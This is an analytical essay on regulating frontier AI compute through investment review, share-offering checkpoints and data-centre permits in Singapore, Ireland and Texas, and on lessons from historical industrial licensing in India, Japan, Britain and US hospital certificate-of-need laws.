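None of these reviews would apply to an American company that builds a cluster in the United States with its own money. Microsoft, which paid for its recent investment with cash from its operations, could order another 100,000 chips for a site in Texas without asking the Treasury or CFIUS for approval.

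| How the money moves | US investment review |
|---|---|
| An American company builds a cluster at home from its own cash | None |
| An American bank lends to an American data centre company | None |
| An American developer sells shares to American investors | None; the SEC reviews disclosure if the sale is public |
| A foreign company buys control of an American developer | CFIUS |
| An American fund buys into a private Chinese developer that trains above 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited |

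CFIUS generally cannot review a new business that a foreign company builds in the United States, as opposed to an existing one it buys, unless the land is near a sensitive site. The British law covers domestic buyers, but a British company that builds its own cluster doesn't have to notify anyone because it hasn't bought a stake in another company.

A government could extend screening to domestic investment, but it would need a different test. CFIUS looks for a threat from the foreign owner. A domestic developer has no foreign owner, so officials would have to judge the project itself.

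### The call to hold back AI share offerings

An opinion article in Common Dreams, published in October 2026 as Anthropic was preparing to list, proposed using the stock market as a checkpoint. It argued that a company that warns of a catastrophe should not be able to sell shares until a public authority can assess the danger.

The article asked Congress to halt public offerings by frontier developers immediately. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, would then have a hundred days to pass a law requiring a federal licence for such offerings. To get one, a developer would need independent tests of its models before deployment, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm it could plausibly cause. Managers and directors who overrode safety findings could be personally liable. Congress did not act in time, and Anthropic raised its $81.3 billion in November, so a moratorium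 now would affect OpenAI and later share sales by companies that have already listed.

The article argues for acting before a developer lists its shares, mainly because once pension and index funds hold them, millions of households will have a financial reason to oppose any slowdown. That is plausible, but those funds already own Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, so much of this opposition exists whether or not another developer lists.

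A delay of a few months would probably not have endangered Anthropic, given the funds it already had, but a long one might have.

### Disclosure review and merit approval

The SEC reviews only disclosure, so it could not have refused the listing on the grounds that AI is dangerous. A company can disclose that its product might cause a catastrophe and still sell shares, as long as the warning is accurate and complete.

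Common Dreams suggested that the SEC use its power over timing. Companies normally postpone the date their registration takes effect until the SEC has finished its questions, then ask it to set a date. Under the proposal, the SEC would not set one until Anthropic explained who would pay for a catastrophe, what insurance it had, and whether its computing contracts allowed a safety pause without penalty. These are useful questions for investors. But a company can stop postponing, and its registration then takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the SEC formally intervenes, for example because the prospectus is misleading. The SEC could therefore have obtained better answers, but probably not a lasting delay.

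Under merit approval, a regulator can refuse a share sale even if the company has disclosed everything. Some American states used this power to protect investors from unfair or very risky offerings. In 1980, Massachusetts stopped its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because officials considered them too risky. The standard objection to merit approval is that it can deny investors large gains, as it did in this case. Congress later barred states from requiring merit approval for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

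Merit review of this kind would not have addressed the article's concern either. The Massachusetts officials asked whether Apple was a good investment for the buyer, and a dangerous AI developer might be an excellent investment. Officials reviewing AI investments would have to ask what the company would do with the money and whether that would endanger other people.

Electric utilities are a closer precedent, since many American utilities still need federal or state approval to issue securities. Federal approval depends on whether the issue is compatible with the public interest and would leave the utility able to serve its customers. But this test is mainly about debt. Customers who depend on one supplier could suffer if it borrowed too much, and officials can judge from its accounts whether its debt is too high. The article's other precedent, the licensing of private nuclear power from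 1954, does concern physical danger, but the government licensed the plants and did not need to control the sale of shares.

### Would a checkpoint on share sales work?

A company that could not sell shares to the public could instead look for private investors, borrow, or lease more of its chips from suppliers. A rule limited to public offerings would mainly delay developers without a rich parent company. That would be unfair to those developers, and it would make the public safer only if they were also more dangerous than the rest.

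The article tries to avoid this by also requiring a licence for frontier work at companies that have already listed, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. That closes most of the gap, but if Microsoft needs a licence for frontier AI even when it sells no shares, Congress could require the same licence of Anthropic without controlling its share sale. The listing would then serve mainly as a deadline for getting the licence, at a time when the developer badly wants the government's consent.

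Blocking public offerings would also deprive the public of information. Anthropic had to publish its computing commitments, its available funds and its account of the risks because it wanted to list. A private company can withhold most of this. A government that blocked listings would need to require the same disclosures from private developers, or it would know less about the companies that worried it most.

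The power to refuse could also become a political tool. The article itself warns that an administration might use it to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. A developer waiting to raise tens of billions of dollars would find it hard to say no. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, though a company whose sale depended on market conditions might give in rather than wait for a court.

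## What happens when permits for data centres and power limit computing capacity?

A developer that buys chips with its own cash avoids the checks on capital but still needs a site for them. A large data centre usually needs several public consents before it can run, and an official can stop it by withholding one. These officials consider noise, water and the strain on the grid, but generally not what the machines will compute.

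### What does a data centre need permission for?

A city can usually decide through zoning whether a site may hold a data centre. The operator then needs a grid connection, and the grid company studies whether its lines and the available power stations can supply the site. Cooling can take a lot of water, which may require another permit. Most data centres also keep backup generators, which need permits because they pollute the air.

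Different authorities often control land use, environmental permits and grid connections. Collins reports in *Abbott puts the brakes on data center permits* that Texas counties generally cannot zone land as cities can, while a state agency controls environmental permits for emergency generators, on-site power plants and water use. The grid operator decides on the connection. A company in Texas can therefore have every permit it needs to build a data centre but no power to run it.

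### How many chips can a megawatt run?

A limit on power is also a limit on chips:

number of chips = site power ÷ (PUE × power per chip)

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Most of the other energy goes to cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,300 watts including its share of the rest of the server. At a 50-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.25, 40 megawatts reach the computing equipment, enough for about 31,000 H100s.

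The table shows how long such a site would take to complete the example run from the first section, which used 100,000 H100s for 90 days. It assumes that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts and that all the chips run at the same share of their peak speed.

| What the 50 megawatts cover | PUE | Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Days for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 1.5 | H100 | 26,000 | 351 |
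| The whole site | 1.25 | H100 | 31,000 | 293 |
| Computing equipment only | Any | H100 | 38,000 | 234 |
| Computing equipment only | Any | Blackwell | 69,000 | 130 |

An operator that replaces its H100s with Blackwell chips gets about 1.8 times the computing power from the same electricity. A power limit therefore allows more computing as chips improve, whereas a limit set in FLOP does not. Like a cap on cluster size, a power limit also slows a training run without limiting its total compute.

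### Singapore: a fixed amount of capacity, awarded by competition

Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because they were putting heavy pressure on its energy and land. The government stopped releasing state land for them and stopped new projects on state land it had already leased out. Existing centres kept running, and Facebook could finish a large one it had announced the year before.

Since the pause ended in 2022, companies have had to compete for permission to build. The Economic Development Board (EDB) and the Infocomm Media Development Authority decide how much capacity to offer.

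| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Offered | About 60 megawatts | At least 200 megawatts |
| Awarded | 80 megawatts, July 2023 | 200 megawatts, August 2026 |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, with 50 megawatts each |
| Highest PUE allowed | 1.3 | 1.25 |

According to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), officials judged the second-round proposals on their benefits to Singapore as a technology hub, their wider economic contribution, and their energy use. At least half the power had to come from approved green sources, such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen. Companies with an exceptional proposal could also approach EDB through a separate scheme. Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application* notes that the second round put more emphasis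 on AI than the first. Applicants therefore improved their chances by bringing advanced AI computing to Singapore, so these criteria would work against a government that wanted less of it.

The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW* reports more than 20 applications for the four awards, which are still provisional. In 18 to 24 months, the authorities will consider whether to hold another round, so a company that lost may have to wait until 2028 to learn whether it can apply again.

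Lianhe Zaobao's *第二轮数据中心提案 四运营商各获50兆瓦容量落户裕廊岛* explains capacity partly as the largest load of computing equipment a site can support. If officials measure the 50-megawatt awards that way, each of the four winners could run about 38,000 H100s, or about 154,000 in total. The system controls growth tightly but leaves most of the country's capacity alone, since Singapore already had more than 1,400 megawatts of data centres and the second round will add roughly 14%.

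Much of the building that Singapore did not allow seems to have gone to nearby Johor and Batam. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the research firm DC Byte counted well over 1,000 megawatts, including sites that companies were still building or planning. Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, attracted several projects too. GDS, one of the winners of Singapore's first round, had by then started building in Johor and chosen a site in Batam.

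The timing and the short distance suggest that the pause pushed some of this investment from Singapore to Johor, but not how much. Johor also had cheaper land and power, and its boom continued after Singapore lifted the pause. Permits were easier to get in Johor, but it later began screening projects too, and by late 2024 its committee had turned down nearly 30% of applications over concerns about local resources.

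### Ireland: connect if you can help the grid

Ireland limited new data centres through grid connections rather than a competition. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to judge each new data centre on whether its area had enough power, whether the centre could supply as much power as it used, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. This came close to a ban around Dublin, where most operators wanted to build, and one of the grid companies expected that to last until about 2028.

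Data centres that already had connection agreements kept them. As these sites filled with equipment, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. The restriction probably prevented a larger increase, but computing capacity kept growing for years under permissions companies already held. Some developers also sought gas network connections to generate their own electricity.

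In December 2025 Ireland's regulator set clearer terms. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, on site or nearby, and eventually meet at least 80% of their yearly use from additional Irish renewable power. A rich company can now get a grid connection by paying for a power plant, which may solve the grid's problem without reducing the risk from a dangerous model.

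### Texas: two pauses in one autumn

Texas had far more requests to connect to its grid than the grid could serve. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection to the state's main grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) puts all connection requests at more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests were for data centres.

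Many of these projects will never be built. The chairman of Texas's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. A developer can ask for power at several sites and build at only one. To discourage this, ERCOT required most large users to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July if they wanted a place in its first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The $5 million required for a 100-megawatt site might deter someone who only hopes to resell a place in the queue, but it is about 0.13% of the price of a finished AI data centre of that size, by Epoch AI's estimate of upfront costs.

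ERCOT stopped the group study on the day of Abbott's order. It also stopped giving approval for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. At a PUE of 1.25, 75 megawatts is enough to power about 46,000 H100s.

The pause had wide exemptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that it did not apply to projects under construction with an approved connection, sites that generate their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. OpenAI's machines at Abilene could keep running. Companies that sell on-site power expected the pause to increase their business, according to New Project Media's *Texas data center pause garners industry support, but brings out behind-the-meter bulls*. They had an obvious interest in promoting this view, but lawyers were also advising developers in a hurry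 to consider alternatives to the grid.

A second order on 21 September made that route much harder. Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that this halt had no fixed end date. A company planning its own gas plant didn't need ERCOT, but it still needed an air permit, so the two pauses together covered many more projects than the first alone.

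La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that in October campaigners noticed some construction permits for data centres were still getting through despite the halt. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made applicants use paper. An authority that orders a halt has to check that its software enforces it.

Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had collected its information about effects on local communities, and the agency resumed issuing permits. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre.

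The grid pause appears to have continued. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no order lifting it. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, and the utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised to halt data centre projects until the legislature passes stricter laws.

The audit may be more useful than the delay. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and left 373 projects out of the study. Of the 465 projects it asked about local effects, 93% replied. In his letter, Abbott (2026) had required details of each project's owners, power, water, public subsidies and effects on neighbours, but not how many AI chips a site would hold or whether anyone would train models there.

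### A national halt on construction

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction across the country. Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data centre in either of two ways:

- Its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale".
- It has a capacity of more than 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or has liquid cooling.

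The bill does not specify how large "at scale" is. The second test is clearer because an inspector can measure power and check the cooling. At a PUE of 1.25, 20 megawatts could power about 12,300 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days at 40% of their peak speed. The test could also cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for weather forecasting.

The bill would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. Unlike Texas, it makes no exception for half-built sites or for companies that generate their own power. Existing centres could keep running, and their owners could keep training models.

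The effect of the halt depends largely on what counts as an upgrade, which the bill doesn't define. If replacing old chips with new ones counts, the halt would roughly freeze the country's AI computing capacity. If it doesn't, an operator could replace H100s with Blackwell chips and get about 1.8 times the computing power without any new construction.

To end the halt, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that did three things and expressly lifted it:

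- They would require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release.
- They would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and share the industry's wealth with the public.
- They would set conditions for new data centres. A new centre could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. It would have to create union jobs, and the communities it affected could reject it.

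Only the last group resembles an ordinary site permit. A company that wants to build in Texas can improve its chances by saving water or paying for its own power lines. Under the bill, even a company with a perfect site would have to wait for Congress to settle questions about AI products and jobs that no builder can resolve. The halt is mainly a way to put pressure on Congress and the industry. It would not lead to control of training either, because the bill would require approval only before release.

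The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, describes the aim as promoting global coordination on AI safety. But the United States doesn't have these laws itself, so the ban would initially cover nearly every country, including close allies. This would make it harder for American companies to move their newest chips abroad and would be very costly for the chip industry.

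### Would siting permits make AI safer?

Siting permits are much easier to enforce than a limit on training runs, because construction is hard to hide. If an operator ignores an order, the grid company can refuse to connect the data centre. Construction also takes long enough for officials to find out about a project and act before the chips are running.

Refusing a data centre also stops all the harmless computing it would have done. An official who refuses one because of its water use has no reason to ask how much of its computing would have been AI training.

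Refusing a permit might not stop the training. A halt on new sites would leave a developer's existing chips in use. If it couldn't get more, it would have to decide whether to cut computing power for research or for customers, and it could reduce free use of its chatbot while continuing to train its next model. Scarcity would also make existing chips more valuable, which could give the largest developers an advantage over start-ups and universities that have to rent.

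A halt of several years would matter more than a pause of a few months, like the one in Texas, which mostly delays projects that need a year or more to build anyway. Developers have been increasing their computing budgets quickly, so a long freeze could make future training runs much smaller than they would otherwise have been. Better chips and training methods would still reduce the effect, and companies could build abroad.

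Governments could get more from these permits by using them to collect information. Texas already asks who owns each project and how much power it will use. It could also ask how many AI chips the operator plans to install, who will rent them, and whether the operator will notify an AI regulator before anyone starts a frontier training run. The regulator would then learn the locations of the largest clusters well before they were ready, and permit officials would not have to evaluate AI models. The regulator would still need another way to learn about clusters that are already running.

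## What happened when governments approved industrial investment project by project?

For much of the twentieth century, officials in India, Japan, Britain and the United States reviewed plans to build factories and hospitals or import technology, asking questions such as whether a project was needed. They could refuse a project that a company wanted and could pay for. Most were trying to save scarce resources or put them to better use, not to prevent a disaster. By contrast, an official who issues a data centre's water permit does not usually ask whether the country needs another data centre.

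### India: a licence for every large factory

India's Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951 put most large-scale manufacturing under central control. According to *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008), a company needed a licence to open a factory, expand one significantly, start a new product line or move. New factories costing less than 500,000 rupees were exempt, and by 1964 the government had raised that limit to 2.5 million for most industries. The exemption did not help companies that already had a licence, which had to apply even to make a new product on their existing machines without investing anything.

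The government wanted the law to make investment follow its five-year plans, prevent monopoly, protect small firms, encourage new entrepreneurs, spread industry across the country and promote modern technology. From 1957 it also used licences to limit machinery imports to what its foreign currency could pay for. These aims often conflicted. One big steel foundry near Bombay might produce more cheaply than five small ones in poorer states, but it would not help those states or small firms.

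Officials based their decisions mainly on whether an industry already had enough capacity to meet expected demand. From 1962 the industry ministry kept three lists of products and revised them every six months. Companies got licences for products on the "free" list without a committee's scrutiny, but were normally refused licences for products on the "rejection" list because the ministry thought it had licensed enough capacity. A Licensing Committee considered applications for products on the "merit" list. A company that needed foreign machinery then had to ask a different committee for the currency. Officials also capped each factory's output and enforced the cap through its allotment of coal and other essential materials, according to Chari (2009), in *Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions*.

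In 1966 India's Planning Commission asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to find out how well industrial licensing worked. His interim report of December 1966 describes a committee that had hundreds or thousands of proposals to consider and no clear criteria for comparing them. Applicants had to state how much power, transport and raw material they would need, but nobody had ever added up these requirements. On 1 January 1964, 251 licensed projects had been waiting more than a year for foreign currency, and 93 of them had received their licences in 1960 or earlier.

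### Did big companies use licences to keep rivals out?

Hazari paid particular attention to Birla, one of India's largest industrial groups. Between 1957 and June 1966, its companies made 938 applications, including some the committee considered more than once, and received 375 approvals. They applied to make almost everything Indian industry could produce except basic steel and electricity.

A licence could keep rivals out even if its owner built nothing. Suppose the planners wanted 100,000 tonnes of new capacity for a chemical, and one group obtained licences for 80,000. Officials would then count most of the target as met and could refuse a rival because the industry had enough licensed capacity, even though the country had no new factories. Applying early also helped, because officials usually licensed 10% to 25% more capacity than the plan called for, but mostly at the start of each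 five-year period. An application they rejected or postponed could also keep its place in the queue, ahead of newcomers.

Hazari concluded that Birla tended to "pre-empt licensable capacity in many industries". He found 209 approved Birla projects that needed imported machinery but had not obtained the foreign currency to buy it. Some applicants hardly existed as manufacturers. Manjushree Industries had share capital of only 5,000 rupees but held licences or preliminary approvals for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning. Another Birla company got a licence to make industrial explosives, could not raise the money, and proposed transferring the licence to a tea company under the same management.

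This is good evidence that Birla collected licences it was not using, but not that it did so to block rivals. The licensing papers omitted another 119 Birla projects that had currency approval, so the group was building more than the first count suggests. A company that expects delays and refusals also has an innocent reason to apply for more licences than it needs. Hazari called it "an open question" whether Birla's applications had shut anyone out. To answer it, he would have had to trace the rivals whose applications officials refused.

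A government committee under Subimal Dutt looked at the problem again in 1969. *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)*, a summary by The 1991 Project, a website about India's economic reforms, says the committee also found that large groups held several licences in the same industry, often for too much capacity and in collusion with officials.

The licensing law was meant to limit the power of large business groups. Hazari's final report, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1967), found that 28 of them received 38% of the investment approved between 1959 and mid-1966, according to the available data. The four largest increased their share from 22.4% to 25.6% over the period, although Birla's share fell. Licensing clearly did not stop these groups from growing, but it may not have caused their growth, since large groups can also raise money more easily.

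Much of the committee's work also concerned small projects. Projects of at least 10 million rupees made up only about a tenth of applications but three quarters of the proposed investment. Hazari thought officials should plan a few important industries carefully and leave most of the rest to the market. He considered it "extremely doubtful" that licensing had directed investment where the planners wanted it, because steel, cement, machinery and fertiliser had all fallen well short of their targets.

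### What changed when India stopped licensing?

India exempted about a third of its industries from licensing in 1985 and most of the rest in 1991. Economists could therefore measure the effects of licensing by comparing industries that no longer needed licences with those that still did.

Aghion and colleagues studied an average of 64 industries in each of 16 states from 1980 to 1997. After an industry left the licensing system, its number of factories rose about 6% relative to industries still under it, so licensing seems to have kept some companies out. Total output rose about 3%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 12%, so the study doesn't show whether delicensing raised output on average.

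The effect varied widely between states. Compared with output in industries that still needed licences, output in delicensed industries rose in nine states and fell in seven. The study's main finding is that industries grew faster after delicensing in states whose labour laws favoured employers. By 1997, manufacturing output in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu was about 10% higher than it would have been if labour law had made no difference to the effects of delicensing. In West Bengal, where the law favoured workers most, it was 18% lower. The researchers scored each state by classifying changes to its labour law as favourable to workers or employers, which other economists have criticised as too crude.

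These estimates assume that the two groups of industries would have followed similar paths if the government had delicensed neither. That is plausible partly because few people expected the reforms. Rajiv Gandhi took power in 1984 after his mother's assassination, and Narasimha Rao took power in 1991 after Rajiv Gandhi's. But ministers chose which industries to delicense first. The government also cut tariffs sharply from 1991, and the 6% estimate doesn't separate the effect of those cuts from that of delicensing. The result about labour law still holds after the researchers account for tariffs and foreign investment.

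Chari avoided the tariff problem by looking only at the 1985 reform, using records from individual factories in 211 industries, 41 of which the government had delicensed. Between 1985 and 1988, some factories closed in both groups and the survivors expanded, especially in the delicensed industries. New factories came later, and from 1988 to 1991 their number grew by over a third in the delicensed industries relative to the rest.

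Chari estimated from this pattern that the reform made the delicensed industries about 22% more productive. The factory records did not follow the same factory from year to year, so the estimate depends on an economic model. In the model, licensing works like a fee for entering an industry plus a tax that rises as a factory grows. Both protect inefficient factories, because the fee keeps out new competitors and the tax stops good factories from expanding. The model then gives:

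average output per factory = highest cost at which a factory survives ÷ (severity of the size limit × (k + 1))

k describes how widely factories differ in efficiency. Chari assumed that new companies needed time to enter, and so used the early growth in factory size to estimate that the reform had relaxed the size limit by about a fifth. By 1991 new competitors had brought the average size back to roughly where it started. If average size was unchanged and the size limit was a fifth less severe, the highest cost at which a factory could survive must also have fallen by about a fifth, meaning that the least efficient factories had closed or improved.

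The 22% gain is much less certain than it looks. Chari treats the long-run change in average size as exactly zero, but the estimate is 3% with a standard error of 13 percentage points. Within the model, the true gain could therefore be close to zero or about twice the 22%. The model also assumes that no factory is large enough to influence prices and that labour and capital cost the same after the reform as before.

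The draft of Chari's 2011 study attributes about three quarters of the gain to easier entry and one quarter to relaxed size limits, although the draft's abstract reverses the shares. This split also comes from the model. If average size ends up unchanged, the share due to relaxing the size limits is 1 ÷ (k + 2), where k is about 2.2.

Between 1985 and 1988, the tendency for more productive factories to employ more people became much stronger in the delicensed industries but barely changed in the others. This suggests that licensing had kept many workers in less productive factories.

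*Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size* (Alfaro and Chari, 2014) found that after licensing ended, many small firms entered the affected industries and resources were better used, but the large incumbents remained dominant and kept growing. Abolishing permits may not be enough to reverse the market power that established companies gained from decades of government protection.

### Japan: foreign technology and the race to build

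Japan's industry ministry, MITI, relied less on formal licences for factories. Its strongest legal power came from the shortage of foreign currency. Under laws of 1949 and 1950, a company needed government approval to pay a foreign firm for technology. The government wanted to save dollars and help Japanese industry catch up. Officials considered whether the technology was important and the applicant could use it. They could also bargain over the terms, since the foreign seller knew that no Japanese company could sign without government approval.

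Governments sometimes misjudged applicants. In 1953 the small company that later became Sony wanted to pay $25,000 for the right to make transistors. MITI, Japan's trade ministry, was reluctant to release the dollars because it considered the firm too inexperienced, and it took several months to approve the deal. Sony used the technology to build the transistor radios that made it famous. The case shows why judging applicants by their experience favours established companies, though one case doesn't show that MITI usually chose badly.

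MITI also tried to stop companies from building too much capacity at the same time. In industries such as steel and petrochemicals, it brought competitors together and encouraged them to agree on who would build next. Much of this was informal "administrative guidance". Companies could legally ignore it, but MITI might later make it harder for them to import raw materials or borrow from banks.

Governments often shared out new capacity in proportion to what each company already had. This looks fair, and officials don't have to judge whose project is best, but it rewards companies for building before they need to.

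Suppose two companies each have 50 units of capacity, and the ministry will soon share out permission for another 100 units in proportion to existing capacity. If neither company builds anything first, each will get 50. If company A quickly builds 20 units that it doesn't need, it will have 70 of the industry's 120 units, so it will receive about 58 of the new ones. Company B can protect its share by also building 20. Each company then gets 50 again, but the industry has 40 units that neither company needed.

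The temptation grows with the number of companies. If ten companies have 10 units each, one that builds 20 more raises its share from 10% to 25%, and its allotment from 10 units to 25.

In *Planning in Japan* (1975), the economist Ryutaro Komiya observed that companies overbuilt mainly in industries where officials could measure capacity with a single number, such as spindles or tonnes a month, and used that number for allocation. MITI's attempt to prevent overbuilding in petrochemicals also failed. In 1967 it decided to approve new ethylene plants only if they could make at least 300,000 tonnes a year, expecting that few companies could afford one. Most of the serious competitors decided they needed one, and the industry soon had more capacity than it could use.

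Economists disagree about whether Japan's industrial policy helped overall. Beason and Weinstein's *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (1993; journal version 1996) found that the government gave a disproportionate share of its help to slow-growing industries, and no evidence that the help made industries more productive. Because the study compares whole industries and measures help such as cheap loans, tax relief and tariffs, it doesn't test whether approving individual projects worked.

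In a 2005 study of Japanese firms from 1957 to 1970, Kozo Kiyota and Tetsuji Okazaki looked more directly at approvals. They found that decisions on foreign technology depended on the applicant's industry and past experience with such technology. Their results were more favorable to the government, because firms that acquired technology went on to build up their capital and perform better. That doesn't quite show that screening worked, because foreign technology may have been useful to any firm that got it. To credit the officials, we would need to know that the firms they refused would have made worse use of it.

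The two studies can both be right, because a ministry may choose reasonably well among companies applying for something valuable and still do little good when it chooses which industries to support.

### Britain: building licences and moving jobs

After the Second World War, Britain was short of steel, timber and building workers. Until 1954 almost anyone putting up a substantial building needed a licence, so that housing, exports and other priorities got the materials first. A licence did not guarantee that materials would be available. By 1947 the government had allowed more projects to begin than the building industry could complete, and it had to cut back its investment programme. India later had a similar problem with foreign currency.

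A second system lasted much longer. Under the Town and Country Planning Act of 1947, a company that wanted to build a factory of more than 5,000 square feet needed an industrial development certificate from the Board of Trade before it could get ordinary planning permission. The government wanted new jobs to go to areas of high unemployment, mainly in Scotland, Wales and northern England, rather than to the crowded South East and Midlands. Officials asked whether the company could reasonably build elsewhere. They were strict just after the war and again in the 1960s, and more relaxed in between. The government changed the size limits several times and gave up the system in the early 1980s, when unemployment was high in the Midlands as well.

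For example, the government would not let the carmaker Rootes expand in Coventry, so Rootes opened a plant at Linwood, near Glasgow, in 1963. Linwood made engine castings, sent them about 300 miles to Coventry for machining, and got them back to put into cars. The plant brought thousands of jobs to an area that needed them, but closed in 1981. Besides the distance, its problems included poor car sales and many strikes.

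The economists Barry Moore, John Rhodes and Peter Tyler estimated in 1986 that regional policy had created about 600,000 manufacturing jobs in the assisted areas between 1960 and 1981, of which about 450,000 still existed in 1981. They compared employment in those areas with the level they expected from the areas' mix of industries and from earlier years, when policy was weaker. The estimate covers grants and wage subsidies as well as certificates, so the certificates account for only part of it. Without the policy, many of the jobs would have existed elsewhere in Britain.

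It is much harder to estimate how much investment the country lost. Suppose officials refuse 100 factories, and 30 of the companies build in Scotland instead, 50 stay in their cramped old buildings, and 20 give up or go abroad. A count of jobs in Scotland will include only the first 30. The country clearly loses the last 20 projects. The 50 companies that stay put lose something too, but their loss won't appear in any record of refusals. The same would be true of an AI developer that was refused a new data centre and carried on less efficiently in its old one.

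### The United States: does this town need another hospital?

In 1974 Congress passed a law that threatened states' federal health funding if they didn't require certificates of need. To get a certificate, a hospital had to show a state agency that the local population needed its project before it could add beds or buy very expensive equipment. At the time, insurers and the government often paid hospitals whatever their care had cost, so legislators worried that a hospital could add unnecessary beds and fill them, at the payers' expense, with patients who could have stayed at home.

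Congress repealed the requirement in 1986, after Medicare had begun to pay hospitals a fixed amount for each type of case. Many states kept their laws, and in many of those states existing hospitals can object when a competitor applies. Their objections give the agency useful local information, but these hospitals have the most to lose from competition.

David Salkever and Thomas Bice reported in 1976 that early programmes had slowed the growth in hospital beds without reducing total investment, because hospitals spent more on new equipment and services instead. Later laws covered more kinds of equipment, but when a government limits something that is easy to count, companies may still spend the money on something it doesn't count.

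Christopher Conover and James Bailey reviewed 90 studies of these laws in 2020. On average, the studies found that the laws increased health spending, the opposite of what Congress wanted. They also found higher death rates among older people overall, but lower death rates after heart surgery. The evidence on access to care was inconclusive. Overall, Conover and Bailey estimated that the laws cost somewhat more than they were worth, but they considered the estimate very uncertain.

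The studies disagree partly because states chose for themselves whether to keep the laws. A state with rapidly rising hospital bills has more reason to keep them, so high spending may be the reason it kept the law rather than a result of the law. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same state before and after repeal, but other health policies often changed at the same time.

The heart surgery result is the most interesting for AI because it concerns safety. If fewer hospitals are allowed to operate, each surgical team gets more practice. A 2002 study in the medical journal JAMA covered about 900,000 older patients who had bypass surgery. In states that had certificate laws throughout the period, hospitals averaged 191 bypass operations a year on older patients, compared with 104 in states without the laws. The death rate was 4.4% in states with the laws and 5.1% in those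 without, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were. But a 2009 study by Vivian Ho and colleagues found that death rates fell faster, at least for a time, in states that dropped their laws.

### What would carry over to AI?

These governments wanted different things from an approval system, and almost none of them was trying to prevent a catastrophe.

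| System | What needed approval | Main aim | What officials asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1951–1991 | Building or expanding a factory | Follow the plan and save foreign currency | Does the industry have enough capacity? |
| Japan, 1950s–1960s | Buying foreign technology | Save foreign currency and catch up | Is it important, and can this company use it? |
| Britain, to 1954 | Most building work | Save materials and labour | Is it urgent? |
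| Britain, 1947 to early 1980s | Larger factories | Move jobs to poorer regions | Could it go elsewhere? |
| United States, from 1974 | Hospital beds and equipment | Limit health spending | Does the area need it? |

An AI approval authority would probably have queues too, as the backlog of American chip licences suggests, although with a high threshold it would have far fewer applicants than India's committee. Indian companies also had to get several consents one after another, and a licence was of little use while they waited for foreign currency. Permits are likewise of little use to a Texas data centre without a grid connection.

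The risk of hoarding depends on whether the government limits the total amount of computing power. If an authority gives a training permit to every developer that meets its safety standard, one developer's permit doesn't reduce the number available to others, so there is little point in hoarding them. If it allows only a fixed amount of computing power, as Singapore does for data centres, a permit becomes valuable even to a company that never uses it. A developer could then apply through several subsidiaries and leave no permits for its rivals.

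Japan's experience shows a particular risk of allocating computing power by developers' existing size. Regulators can easily add up a company's chips in H100-equivalents, which is the kind of single number that Komiya worried about. If developers expected the government to freeze their relative shares next year, they would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as possible this year, which would initially speed up the race the policy was meant to slow.

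Established companies could also benefit even if there were no limit on the total. An authority could reasonably trust developers with a good safety record, but a new company can't have one. MITI had the same problem with Sony. Existing developers would know the reviewers and could argue for standards that suited their own methods.

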